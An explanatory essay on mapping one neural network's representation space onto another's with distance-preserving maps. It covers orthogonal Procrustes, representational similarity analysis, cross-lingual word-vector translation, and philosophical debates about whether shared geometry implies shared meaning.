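# Mapping One Neural Network's Representation Space onto Another's with Distance-Preserving Maps

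## Representation spaces and the maps between them

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many simple steps, and training adjusts the constants in those steps (the weights) until the results are useful. The intermediate steps turn each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the network's representation of that input. Two separately trained networks produce quite different lists for the same sentence, but a single rotation, or something close to one, can sometimes map all of one network's lists onto the other's.

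Such a map may let an engineer plug a component of one model into another without retraining either. It may also let a thief extract facts about private documents from a stolen database of vectors. These maps also bear on an older, more philosophical question of whether systems that learn about the world separately end up describing it in the same way.

### From a sentence to a point

A text model splits a sentence into words or pieces of words and looks up a stored list of numbers for each piece. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Some layers also mix the lists of neighbouring words, so that the numbers for "bank" depend on whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. At the end, the model averages the lists or keeps one of them to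 represent the whole sentence. An image model starts from the brightness of pixels and proceeds in much the same way.

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a list of numbers. The list is usually called an embedding when it is the network's output and the purpose of training was to place similar inputs near each other. The network's designers choose the length of the list. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses encoders that produce 512 numbers (CLIP, which handles images as well as text), 768 (GTR and several others) and 2,560 (Qwen).

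Two numbers fix a point on a map, and 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but the school formula for distance carries over unchanged:

‖v − w‖ = √((v₁ − w₁)² + … + (vₙ − wₙ)²)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product, v · w (the sum of the products of their matching entries), divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length doesn't affect it, so the points (1,0) and (3,0) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are a distance of 2 apart. For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine similarity determine each other, because the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

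A single coordinate of an embedding, such as the 212th, usually has no meaning that anyone can name. Training an embedding model shapes the relations between points, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, but it leaves the position and orientation of the whole set of points largely unconstrained.

### Why two networks' coordinates do not line up

The most obvious obstacle to comparing two representation spaces is a difference in width, since a list of 512 numbers can't be subtracted from a list of 768. Even when the widths match, the coordinates are hard to compare because they depend on the random initial weights and the random order of the training data. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) shows this with a small example. Moschella trained the same autoencoder (a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds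 it) several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The narrow layer held only two numbers, so he could plot the representations directly. The plots differed each time, but the distances between points stayed approximately the same. He cautions that this similarity holds only in the region where the data lie and may not extend to unfamiliar inputs.

For full-sized text encoders, Jha and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing raw vectors for the same texts. The average cosine similarity between GTR and another encoder, GTE, was 0.04. When they ranked 8,192 candidate vectors by similarity to each source vector, the right text ranked about 4,081st on average, close to the 4,096 expected from random guessing. The exception was GTE, E5 and Stella, which all build on the same older language model, BERT. Their raw vectors for the same text had similarities between 0.38 and 0.68,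 enough to pick out the right text almost every time. Presumably the three inherited a common orientation from BERT.

Some changes to a network's weights alter its representations but not its output. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, only swaps two coordinates of the representation. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another such change in ReLU networks, which is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant. This rescales the neuron's coordinate and so changes the distances between representations.

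*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) gives a reason to expect a rotation rather than a stretch, based on how training begins. Initial weights are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, so their joint distribution is the same in every direction. Inserting a fixed rotation after a layer therefore leaves the probabilities of the possible courses of training unchanged, whereas an arbitrary linear map generally changes them. This is a good argument for treating rotated copies as equivalent, but it does not prove that two trained networks differ in no other way. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) accordingly introduces the preservation of angles under retraining as its "core assumption". *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) makes the same assumption and specifies the maps as rotations, reflections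 and rescaling.

### Strict maps and loose ones

An isometry is a map that preserves the distance between every two points. Conrad proves in *Isometries of Rn* that every isometry of n-dimensional Euclidean space sends each point x to Qx + t, where t is a fixed shift and Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that its columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. An isometry with no shift is called an orthogonal map, and it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Looser classes of maps don't have to preserve distances, which allows a better fit.

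| Map | Form | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal map | Qx | distances, lengths, dot products, cosine similarity |
| Isometry | Qx + t | distances, and angles within any triangle of points |
| Near-isometry | any | distances to within a stated margin, say 5% |
| Linear map | Mx, any matrix M | the origin, sums of vectors, midpoints |
| Affine map | Mx + t | midpoints, and proportions along a straight line |

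Shifting all the points by the same vector preserves the distances between them but can change their cosine similarity, which measures angles from the origin. For example, the points (1,0) and (0,2) have cosine similarity 0, but adding 10 to every coordinate raises it to 0.99. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, notes that uniform scaling, by contrast, multiplies all distances by the same factor and preserves the angles.

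Strictly speaking, a rotation can't map between spaces of different widths. A linear map can embed a 512-dimensional space in a 768-dimensional one while preserving all distances. A linear map in the other direction must collapse at least 256 dimensions, which leaves the distances between data points nearly unchanged only if the data vary very little along those dimensions.

Researchers disagree about how loose a map to allow. Some hold that any invertible linear map should count as harmless, since the next layer of the network could undo it. The survey also reports the objection that such maps make almost everything equivalent once the space has more dimensions than there are inputs. For example, with 100 texts in 768 dimensions, a linear map can carry the texts' vectors onto any other 100 vectors, even random ones, provided that the original 100 are linearly independent (none is a weighted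 sum of the others). A perfect fit on those texts is therefore no evidence that the spaces are similar. An isometry can fit perfectly only if all 4,950 distances between the texts already match across the two spaces. That condition is hard to meet, so a perfect fit with an isometry is informative.

Conversely, if two finite sets of points in the same space have equal distances between all corresponding pairs, then a rigid motion (another name for an isometry) carries one set onto the other. *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* (Boutin and Kemper, 2018) states this as a well-known fact. To prove it, we can shift both sets so that their first points sit at the origin. The squared distance between p and q equals p · p + q · q − 2 p · q, so the distances determine every dot product, and the dot products determine the arrangement up to an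 orthogonal map.

### Three points and a quarter turn

Suppose one network represents the sentences A, B and C as the points (1,0), (0,2) and (−2,0). A second network represents them as the same points rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so A, B and C are now at (0,1), (−2,0) and (0,−2). Every sentence has different coordinates, and the point (−2,0), which represented C in the first network, represents B in the second. The distances between the sentences are the same in both networks, with √5 between A and B, √8 between B and C, and 3 between A and C.

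| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | √(1² + 2²) = √5 ≈ 2.24 | √(2² + 1²) = √5 |
| B and C | √(2² + 2²) = √8 ≈ 2.83 | √(2² + 2²) = √8 |
| A and C | 3 | 3 |

Suppose we erase the labels in the second network, leaving three anonymous points. We can still recover both the pairing and the map from the distances alone. In the first network, A is the point where the sides of length √5 and 3 meet. In the second network, only (0,1) fits that description, so it must be A. The same reasoning identifies B and C. Once the points are paired, only one isometry of the plane is possible, because an isometry is determined by where it sends three points that do not lie on a line.

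If C moves to (−1,0), the distance from B to C becomes √5, the same as from A to B, and the distance from A to C becomes 2. After the quarter turn, the three points are (0,1), (−2,0) and (0,−1). B is still easy to identify as the point where the two equal sides meet, but the distances don't show whether A is (0,1) and C is (0,−1) or the other way round. The quarter turn produces the first pairing, while the reflection that sends (x, y) to (−y, −x) produces the second and also preserves every distance. An analyst who chose the reflection would swap the sentences for A and C, and checking distances would not reveal the mistake.

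A near tie causes almost as much trouble. With C at (−1.1, 0), the two sides differ by about 2%, so if the second network reproduces the first one's distances only to within 5%, the pairing is again close to a guess.

With more points, there are dangers besides ties. An unlabelled list of distances always determines three points up to a rigid motion, but Boutin and Kemper (2018), in *On Reconstructing n-Point Configurations from the Distribution of Distances or Areas*, show that it can fail to determine four or more. For example, adding (3,1) to the points (0,0), (4,0) and (1,1) gives a trapezium, and adding (1,−1) instead gives a kite, but both shapes have the same six distances: √2 twice, 2, √10 twice, and 4. Boutin and Kemper also prove that the list determines most configurations of n points in m dimensions when n is at least m + 2. Checking a particular configuration can be slow. Their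 simple program, which they had not written for speed, took about 16 hours on eight points in the plane. A search over thousands of embeddings needs approximate methods.

### What the analyst has, and what counts as success

The difficulty of finding a map depends mostly on the number of paired examples, which are inputs whose representations are known in both models. Moschella calls them "parallel anchors". With many pairs, the problem is close to routine, because a standard calculation called orthogonal Procrustes gives the best-fitting orthogonal map directly. In 768 dimensions, 768 linearly independent pairs are enough to determine such a map if the data have no noise. Having only 50 pairs would determine the map in 50 dimensions and leave it undetermined in the other 718, so one has to use other information, such as the shapes of the two models' point clouds, or use the 50 pairs to guess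 more pairs.

When no pairs are known, the problem takes two forms, which Jha and colleagues stress are different. In the first, both collections of vectors come from the same inputs and only the correspondence is missing, as in the three-point example. In the second, which is their setting, the analyst has vectors that an unknown encoder made from unknown documents, and cannot run that encoder. The analyst does have a different encoder and knows that the documents are, say, English text. The vectors may have no true partners, in which case the analyst has only two clouds of points that might have the same shape.

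Two networks' representation spaces might have the same shape because neural networks are converging on one shared representation, even when their training objectives, data and kinds of input differ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) puts forward this conjecture. The shared representation would be a statistical model of the reality behind the data, and larger and more capable models should come closer to it. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks with the same objective and the same kind of input, in which the spaces are similar enough that one can learn to translate between them without any paired examples. The evidence for convergence is disputed, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines it.

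Researchers also mean different things when they report that a map works. The simplest test is whether the translated vector lies close to the vector that the target model gives for the same input. Retrieval is a stricter test, since the translated vector has to be closer to the right target than to any other. A map can do well on the first test and fail the second. Jha and colleagues' method translated GTR vectors into E5's space with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 and found the right text 84% of the time. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, a baseline that pairs up two sets so that their internal distances agree as well as possible, also scored 0.83 but almost never found the right text. E5's vectors evidently point in such similar directions that a wrong answer can score almost as high as a right one.

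A more practical test is model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe. It connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted affine map, then checks whether the combined network still performs its task. This tests whether the later layers can use the early layers' output, though they may need only part of it. An affine map can change distances, so success does not show that distances in the two representation spaces agree.

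The remaining test is to recover content from the translated vectors. Jha and colleagues compared these vectors with the embeddings of a list of attributes, such as the topics of tweets or the diseases in patient records, and checked whether the closest attributes were correct. They also turned translated vectors back into text and used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the text revealed anything in the original document, so a reconstruction can pass even if most of its wording is wrong.

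## Why distances between points might carry meaning

A distance-preserving map keeps the shape of a set of points, but it may not keep what the points represent. The vector that a text model computes for "lemon" has no colour or taste, so it can't represent lemons by resembling them. But it is closer to the vector for "lime" than to the vector for "lorry", just as lemons are more like limes than like lorries. Perhaps the content of a representation lies in its relations to other representations. If so, a map that preserves those relations preserves the content.

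The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman defended a view of this kind in 1970, which they called second-order isomorphism. In a first-order isomorphism, each representation would resemble its object, so a mental image of a square would itself have to be square in some sense. A second-order isomorphism requires only that the similarities among representations match the similarities among objects. They asked people how alike the shapes of American states were. People gave much the same answers whether they saw the outlines or only read the names, which suggests that their memories preserved the similarities between the shapes.

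*Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation* applies the idea to vision, proposing that we represent a shape by listing how similar it is to a number of reference shapes. A horse might score high on similarity to a donkey, lower for a dog and close to zero for a teapot. These lists are faithful to the world if similar shapes receive similar lists, even though nothing in a horse's list looks like a horse.

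Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make the same case for AI models. Retraining changes the coordinates but largely keeps the relations between vectors, as with Moschella's autoencoders. They infer that the information is relational, and that a vector has semantic information only alongside many other vectors. This goes a little further than the observation supports, since something outside the space, such as the photographs or sentences that produce the vectors, may also contribute to what they mean.

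### A common measure for different networks

In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, which has one axis for each neuron, and that concepts with similar meanings lie close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that this gave no way to compare concepts across networks. They argued that positions are comparable only within a single space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions are the same. But two brains have different numbers of neurons, wired differently. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we would first have to show that the dimensions of your space mean the same as the dimensions of mine, which presupposes the sameness of meaning we were trying to explain.

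They also thought the proposal led to holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. If what I mean by "dog" depends on what I mean by "lightbulb" and every other word, then two people who mean different things by one word mean different things by all of them, and it's hard to see how they could communicate.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, accepted that a representation's relations to other representations determine its meaning, but denied that this makes two networks incomparable. We can compare the distances between points in each space without identifying the dimensions of either space, and even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. On their account, two points in different networks represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their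 own networks.

They present the same m inputs to both networks and record the activations of the hidden units, the neurons between input and output. Within each network, they compute the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation vectors, giving a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances. They then compute the correlation between the two lists. A correlation of 1 means one list is an exact, increasing straight-line function of the other, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The result doesn't change if we move either space rigidly or rescale it uniformly.

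### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried this out on small networks that sorted colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They had 627 samples, each with measurements of light at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres. In their first experiment they reduced each sample to 12 measurements and coded these in several ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species:

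- The "real" coding used 12 numbers between 0 and 1.
- The binary coding wrote each measurement as eight zeros and ones, making 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian coding spread each measurement over five units, with the units nearest to its value responding most.
- The sequential coding discarded the measurements and used the sample's serial number, from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit.

The serial numbers carried some information about colour because the samples were sorted by colour (the first 115 were all red). For each coding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used a fuller "real" coding, with all 61 measurements, and a variant of the sequential coding. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

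| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same coding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and Gaussian codings with one another | above 0.8 |
| Same coding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential coding, second experiment | about 0.3 |

These results answer part of the 1992 objection by showing that networks with different numbers of neurons can be compared on a common measure and can score highly on it. The hidden layers also did not simply copy their inputs. In the second experiment, the average correlation between distances among hidden activations and distances among inputs was only 0.23 for the "real" inputs and 0.33 for the sequential inputs.

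The evidence about different "species" is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already correlated at nearly 1 before any training, and the binary inputs correlated at about 0.6 with both, so these networks started with fairly similar representations of the samples. Only the sequential inputs were very different, and networks that used them agreed somewhat less with the others in the first experiment and barely agreed with the "real" networks in the second. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause of the low figure. They may be right, but they did not report a longer training run to test this.

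All the networks also learned the same five labels, and that could produce much of the agreement by itself. A network with at least four hidden units could put every red sample at one point, every yellow sample at another, and so on, with the five points equally far apart. The distance between two samples would then be zero if they had the same colour and some fixed number otherwise. The distances in any two such networks would have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither network distinguishes shades of red. So a high correlation may reflect little more than agreement about which samples belong together.

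Perfect correlation between distances is also a looser standard than isometry. Suppose the distances among three inputs are 1, 2 and 2 in one network and 3, 4 and 4 in another. The correlation is 1 because each distance is 2 greater in the second network, but the triangles have different shapes, so no rotation and rescaling can turn one into the other.

Distance comparison has nonetheless become a standard tool. Neuroscientists faced a similar difficulty when testing network models against brain recordings, since nobody knows which unit in a model corresponds to which recorded cell. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed comparing the pattern of similarities in the model with the pattern in the brain.

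### Fodor and Lepore's rejoinder

Churchland welcomed the experiment as a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. He argued that if two activation spaces of different dimension both contain a solid of the same shape, then each has a subspace of the right dimension to hold that solid, and we can easily compare the two solids there by shape alone.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had answered a different question. Each axis of an activation space is a neuron, and a position on it is that neuron's level of excitation. In a semantic space, the axes are properties such as hardness or weight, and a position reflects a belief about how hard or heavy something is. Laakso and Cottrell had perhaps shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore compared this to asking how valves and transistors can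 both be amplifiers, a reasonable question that has nothing in particular to do with meaning. Churchland needed a further argument to get from similar brain states to similar contents, and they could find none in his work.

They added an example against comparing subspaces. Suppose our concepts of a rock have the same position on three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. You also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are more animate than turtles. My space is a subspace of yours, yet our concepts of a rock seem quite different.

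This example is a good objection to Churchland's subspaces but a weaker one to Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances in the whole space. Say rocks and bricks are 0.2 apart in my space, and you rate rocks 0.8 higher than bricks for animacy. They are then √(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.82 apart in your space, so the disagreement lowers the correlation between our distances. Extra neurons needn't bring extra beliefs. In the colour networks, going from three hidden units to ten barely changed the distances.

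A harder problem is how much disagreement to allow. If you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara, are our concepts of Nebraska still similar? A correlation measures how closely our distances agree, but the method doesn't specify how high it must be for our concepts to count as similar.

Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content would be much use even if we had it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. A landscape with a tiger in it may look very like the same landscape without one, and animals have brains largely to notice such differences. Unlike identity, similarity is always similarity in some respect, and which respect can matter a great deal. I think this is their most useful point for anyone who wants to extract content through a map, because distances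 can agree very well on average while the one small difference that matters is lost.

### Same geometry, same information, same meaning

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims about a pair of representation spaces. They have the same geometry if the distances between corresponding points match. They have the same information if someone can work out the same things from either one. They have the same meaning if corresponding points are about the same things.

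Two spaces can contain the same information but have very different geometry. Each of the 627 colour samples has its own serial number, so anyone with a table of the samples could use the number to look up all the measurements. The sequential coding therefore has all the information in the "real" coding for those samples, although distances in the two codings are almost uncorrelated. The information is much harder to use in the sequential coding, and a new sample's serial number is useless without the table.

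Two spaces with identical geometry contain the same information for anyone who has the map between them. If an isometry carries each point in the first space to its partner in the second, any program that reads facts from the second space also works on the first after we apply the map. Approximately matching geometry doesn't guarantee this. If the vectors for "the cage is locked" and "the cage is not locked" lie very close together, a map that distorts distances by a few per cent might make them indistinguishable. Two systems can also have similar geometry but work differently. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some of the contradictory findings about whether neural networks resemble primate vision to researchers wrongly inferring similar mechanisms from similar patterns of distances.

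Two representations can carry the same information without having the same meaning. An aircraft's pressure altimeter is a barometer with a different scale. Side by side, the two instruments respond to the same air pressure, and their needles could move together exactly. Yet the barometer's reading is about the weather and the altimeter's is about height, because people built and use them for different purposes.

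### Newman's objection

A much older argument casts doubt on the idea that structure could determine what representations are about. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, not its intrinsic character. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, pointed out that we would then know almost nothing about that world.

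Under Newman's definition, a set of objects A with a relation R has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners in B stand in S. For example, suppose A is a group of people and R is acquaintance. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between every two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people.

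But a relation, in this sense, is just a list of which objects go with which. For any collection with the right number of members, we can write a list that gives it whatever structure we like. So if we know only that the world has structure W under *some* relation, we know nothing about it except how many things it contains.

The same trick works for distances. The sentences A, B and C in the earlier example were √5, √8 and 3 apart. We can stipulate that a teapot and the Moon are √5 "apart", the Moon and the Battle of Hastings √8, and the teapot and the battle 3. The sentences now have the same structure as these three things, but they obviously aren't about those things.

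Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of networks avoids this objection because they chose Euclidean distance before looking at the results and paired the points by the input that produced them, so the agreement they found was not guaranteed. The objection applies to the claim that we can tell what a network's points represent from its geometry alone. Anyone who makes that claim has to specify which relation among things in the world the distances are supposed to match.

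Similarity is the natural candidate for what distances represent, but we need to specify in what respect things are similar. A lemon resembles a lime in taste and a canary in colour. Townsend (2023), who extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to networks with more varied settings, describes a family of theories in which relations between representations correspond to the organisation of the *relevant* aspects of what they represent. That restriction rules out the teapot example, but something other than the geometry has to determine which aspects are relevant.

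### Swapping the colours

Even when the relation is fixed, a structure may fit more than one assignment of content. The traditional example is the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment in which one person's colour experiences are systematically swapped relative to another's, though both use colour words the same way. Philosophers use it to argue that experience involves more than physical or functional facts. PhilPapers' *the inverted spectrum*, a guide to this literature, explains that the argument depends on colour sensations having an axis of symmetry, so that flipping them about it would preserve all the relations between them.

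The symmetry argument applies to networks even if they have no experiences. A network might place red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, in that order, at the corners of a regular hexagon. Flipping the hexagon about the line from red to cyan swaps yellow with magenta and green with blue, but leaves every distance unchanged. A regular hexagon has twelve such symmetries, including the one that moves nothing. An analyst who has two of these networks and no labels therefore has twelve ways to match them that preserve distances equally well, only one of which is correct.

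The usual reply is that real structures are asymmetric. If we pull yellow outward from the centre of the hexagon, only two of the twelve symmetries remain. If we also pull red out by a different amount, only the trivial symmetry remains, and the distances determine the matching. In general, distances determine the matching exactly when no reshuffling of the points preserves them all. Thousands of text embeddings are unlikely to have an exact symmetry, so this reply looks promising for large models. A near-symmetry can still mislead, however, like the near tie in the three-point example.

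The reply is less secure for human colour experience. People's colour similarities are less regular than a hexagon, but colours can be arranged in a space in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia* warn against assuming that exactly one of them is the real one. *The scrambling theorem* (2006) offers a proof that any one-to-one scrambling of colour experiences is logically possible, whether or not colour space has symmetries. Symmetry may not be needed because, if we scramble the relations between the experiences along with the experiences themselves, the overall structure stays the same, much as it did when Newman was free to choose his relation. Whether that is legitimate depends on whether the similarity of orange to red belongs to the experiences themselves. We can't do the same with vectors, because their coordinates determine the distances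 between them.

### Links to the world

An asymmetric arrangement of points can determine which point in one network corresponds to which point in another, but it can't show that either network represents anything. Seven pebbles on a beach might happen to lie in the shape of the Plough. Each pebble would then correspond to exactly one star, but the pebbles wouldn't refer to the stars.

The obvious omission is a causal connection to the world. By 1998 Churchland held that a point gets its content partly from its position among the other points and partly from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. The colour networks had such relations, at least indirectly, since instruments had measured the light from real samples. Fodor and Lepore thought Churchland had conceded too much. They argued that if causal contact with red things gives the redness dimension its content, causal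 contact with dogs could give the concept of a dog its content, and the geometry would not be needed to explain it.

One answer is that causal links might fix a few points and the geometry might fix the rest. Ramidi and Scharp describe Aho and colleagues' simulation of early word learning, which works this way. The simulated learner has one set of embeddings for words and another for images, and it starts with the correct word-image pairs for a small set of concepts. It then matches two new words to two new images by choosing the pairing that best aligns their similarities to the known concepts. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. The task is an easy choice between two options, and it concerns how meanings are learned rather than what meaning consists in, but it shows that geometry can reduce the number of direct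 links a learner needs.

Some philosophers doubt that causal links help as much as this suggests. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends Newman's objection to all causal theories of perception. It argues that anyone who accepts such a theory has to give up an attractive belief, such as the belief that our perceptual concepts refer to the intrinsic properties of objects. This is a serious problem for a theory of human knowledge, but it seems less serious here, since an engineer who wants to know whether a vector came from a document about diabetes doesn't need the vector to capture the intrinsic nature of the disease.

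Causal links also bear on why separately trained networks would have similar geometry. Ramidi and Scharp accept that they often do, but reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which they take to mean that the shared structure reveals a fundamental level of reality. The structure might instead come from the embedding algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the environments people live in. Two text models might have similar distances between colour words simply because people with similar eyes wrote both sets of training data.

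## Maps fitted on paired examples

Similar distances in two spaces suggest that a map between them exists, but to use one model's vectors in another we need the map itself. With paired examples, the orthogonal Procrustes calculation gives the best orthogonal map in one step. Peter Schönemann worked it out in his 1964 thesis. It is named after Procrustes, a bandit in Greek myth who stretched his victims or cut off their limbs to fit them to his bed, although orthogonal maps leave lengths unchanged.

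### The orthogonal Procrustes solution

Put the paired vectors in two tables, X and Y, so that row i of X and row i of Y represent the same input in the two networks. We want the orthogonal matrix R that brings XR as close as possible to Y. (The vectors are now rows, so the matrix goes on the right.) The error to minimise is ‖XR − Y‖², the sum of the squared distances between the mapped vectors and their partners. Expanding the square gives

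‖XR − Y‖² = ‖XR‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on its diagonal. This particular trace is the sum of the dot products between the mapped vectors and their partners. An orthogonal map leaves lengths alone, so ‖XR‖² equals ‖X‖² whichever R we choose. Only the last term depends on R, and we need the R that makes the trace as large as possible.

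The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix as a product USVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal, and S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds non-negative numbers called singular values. In other words, every matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, with reflections allowed. We apply this to XᵀY. The trace of a product doesn't change when we move its last factor to the front, so

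tr(RᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀRᵀUS) = z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + …

where Z = VᵀRᵀU and s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can be greater than 1. The sum therefore can't exceed s₁ + s₂ + …, and it reaches that value when Z is the identity matrix, which means R = UVᵀ. The solution keeps both rotations in XᵀY and drops the stretch between them.

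In the quarter-turn example, the rows of X are (1,0), (0,2) and (−2,0), and the rows of Y are (0,1), (−2,0) and (0,−2). Multiplying the first column of X by the second column of Y gives 1×1 + 0×0 + (−2)×(−2) = 5, which is the top right entry of XᵀY. The whole calculation runs as follows:

- XᵀY = [[0, 5], [−4, 0]]
- U = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], S = [[5, 0], [0, 4]], Vᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]
- R = UVᵀ = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

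This R sends (1,0) to (0,1) and (0,2) to (−2,0), as it should. The squared lengths in each table add up to 9, as do the singular values, so the remaining error is 9 + 9 − 2×9 = 0.

### Shifts, scales and unequal widths

If the map can include a shift, we first subtract the mean row from each table. For any R, the best shift moves the mean of the mapped vectors onto the mean of their partners, so once both means are zero, the best shift is zero too. In the example, the means are (−1/3, 2/3) and (−2/3, −1/3). R already maps one to the other, so the best shift is zero.

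To allow uniform scaling, we keep the same R and multiply it by c = (s₁ + s₂ + …)/‖X‖², which is 9/9 = 1 in the example. Noise lowers c, because a shorter mapped vector adds less error when it points the wrong way. Fitting in the opposite direction gives the same singular values but a scale of c′ = (s₁ + s₂ + …)/‖Y‖². With perfect data, c′ is 1/c. More generally, for centred data, cc′ is the share of the variation in one set of vectors that the scaled map predicts from the other.

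Suppose X has 512 columns and Y has 768. Adding 256 zeros to the end of each row of X doesn't change the distances between rows, and we can then solve the problem as before. The last 256 rows of the resulting matrix multiply only zeros, so we can delete them. The remaining 512 rows each have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Any matrix R with this property preserves distances, because ‖xR‖² = xRRᵀxᵀ and RRᵀ is the identity.

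To map from 768 dimensions to 512, we pad Y instead. Anything the map puts in the 256 extra columns counts as error in the fit and is lost when we drop those columns. If we don't penalize those columns, the problem is harder because the length of XR depends on R, so the derivation above no longer works.

### How many pairs are enough

Without noise, k pairs with linearly independent source vectors are enough to determine a linear map in k dimensions. Every other source vector is a weighted sum of those k, and the map must send it to the same weighted sum of their partners. With only these k pairs, X is square and invertible, so R = X⁻¹Y.

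With k − 1 pairs, one direction is left, at right angles to all the known vectors. A vector in that direction must map to one of the same length at right angles to all the known vectors' partners, which leaves two opposite choices. Suppose we know only B's pair, (0,2) and (−2,0). Then (1,0) may go to (0,1), which gives the quarter turn, or to (0,−1), which gives the reflection that sends (x, y) to (−y, −x). XᵀY now has singular values 4 and 0, and because of the zero we can flip the sign of the matching column of U, which changes R but not the error. If we knew the map was a proper rotation, we could rule out the reflection, but there's rarely a reason to assume this about neural networks, since swapping two neurons turns a rotation into a reflection.

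Fewer pairs leave much more of the map undetermined. For example, an orthogonal map in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free angles, and 50 exact pairs do not fix 257,403 of them.

Noise raises the number of pairs we need. Suppose a vector has length 2 and its partner lies 0.2 to one side of where it should be. A map based on this pair alone is about 6 degrees off. With 25 such pairs and independent errors, the typical error falls to about 1 degree, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Quadrupling the number of pairs only halves the error. Short vectors are much less useful, since the same displacement turns a vector of length 0.2 by 45 degrees. Directions along which the data barely vary therefore need the most pairs to fit accurately.

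### Translating words with a dictionary

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, fitted a linear map between the word vectors of two languages. They trained a small network on English text to predict a word from its neighbours, which places words with similar contexts close together, and trained another on Spanish text. They then translated the 5,000 most frequent English words with Google Translate and found the matrix that mapped the English vectors to those of their Spanish translations with the smallest squared error. They did not require the matrix to be orthogonal. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and picked the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

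On the next 1,000 words, the map's first guess was right 33% of the time, and the right word was among its top five guesses 51% of the time. The first guess was right 13% of the time when based on spelling, and 19% with an older method that counted neighbouring words. From English to Czech, where spelling helps less, the map scored 27%. These figures somewhat understate the map's accuracy because Mikolov and colleagues counted synonyms as mistakes. Training on billions of words of news raised the English–Spanish scores to 53% for the first guess and 75% for the top five. The abstract's figure of almost 90% for the top five applies only to the 54% of words whose mapped vectors were closest to their nearest Spanish word.

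Mikolov and colleagues described the relation between the languages' vector spaces as a rotation and scaling. But their best English-to-Spanish results came from mapping 800-dimensional English vectors to 200-dimensional Spanish ones, so the map collapsed at least 600 dimensions.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) made the case for an orthogonal map in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*. They noticed that the method used three different measures of closeness: dot products to train the vectors, squared distance to fit the map and cosine similarity to choose the translation. To fix this, they forced every word vector to have length 1 during training and restricted the map to orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. In each of ten rounds, they fitted the map on nine-tenths of 6,000 English–Spanish pairs and tested it on the rest.

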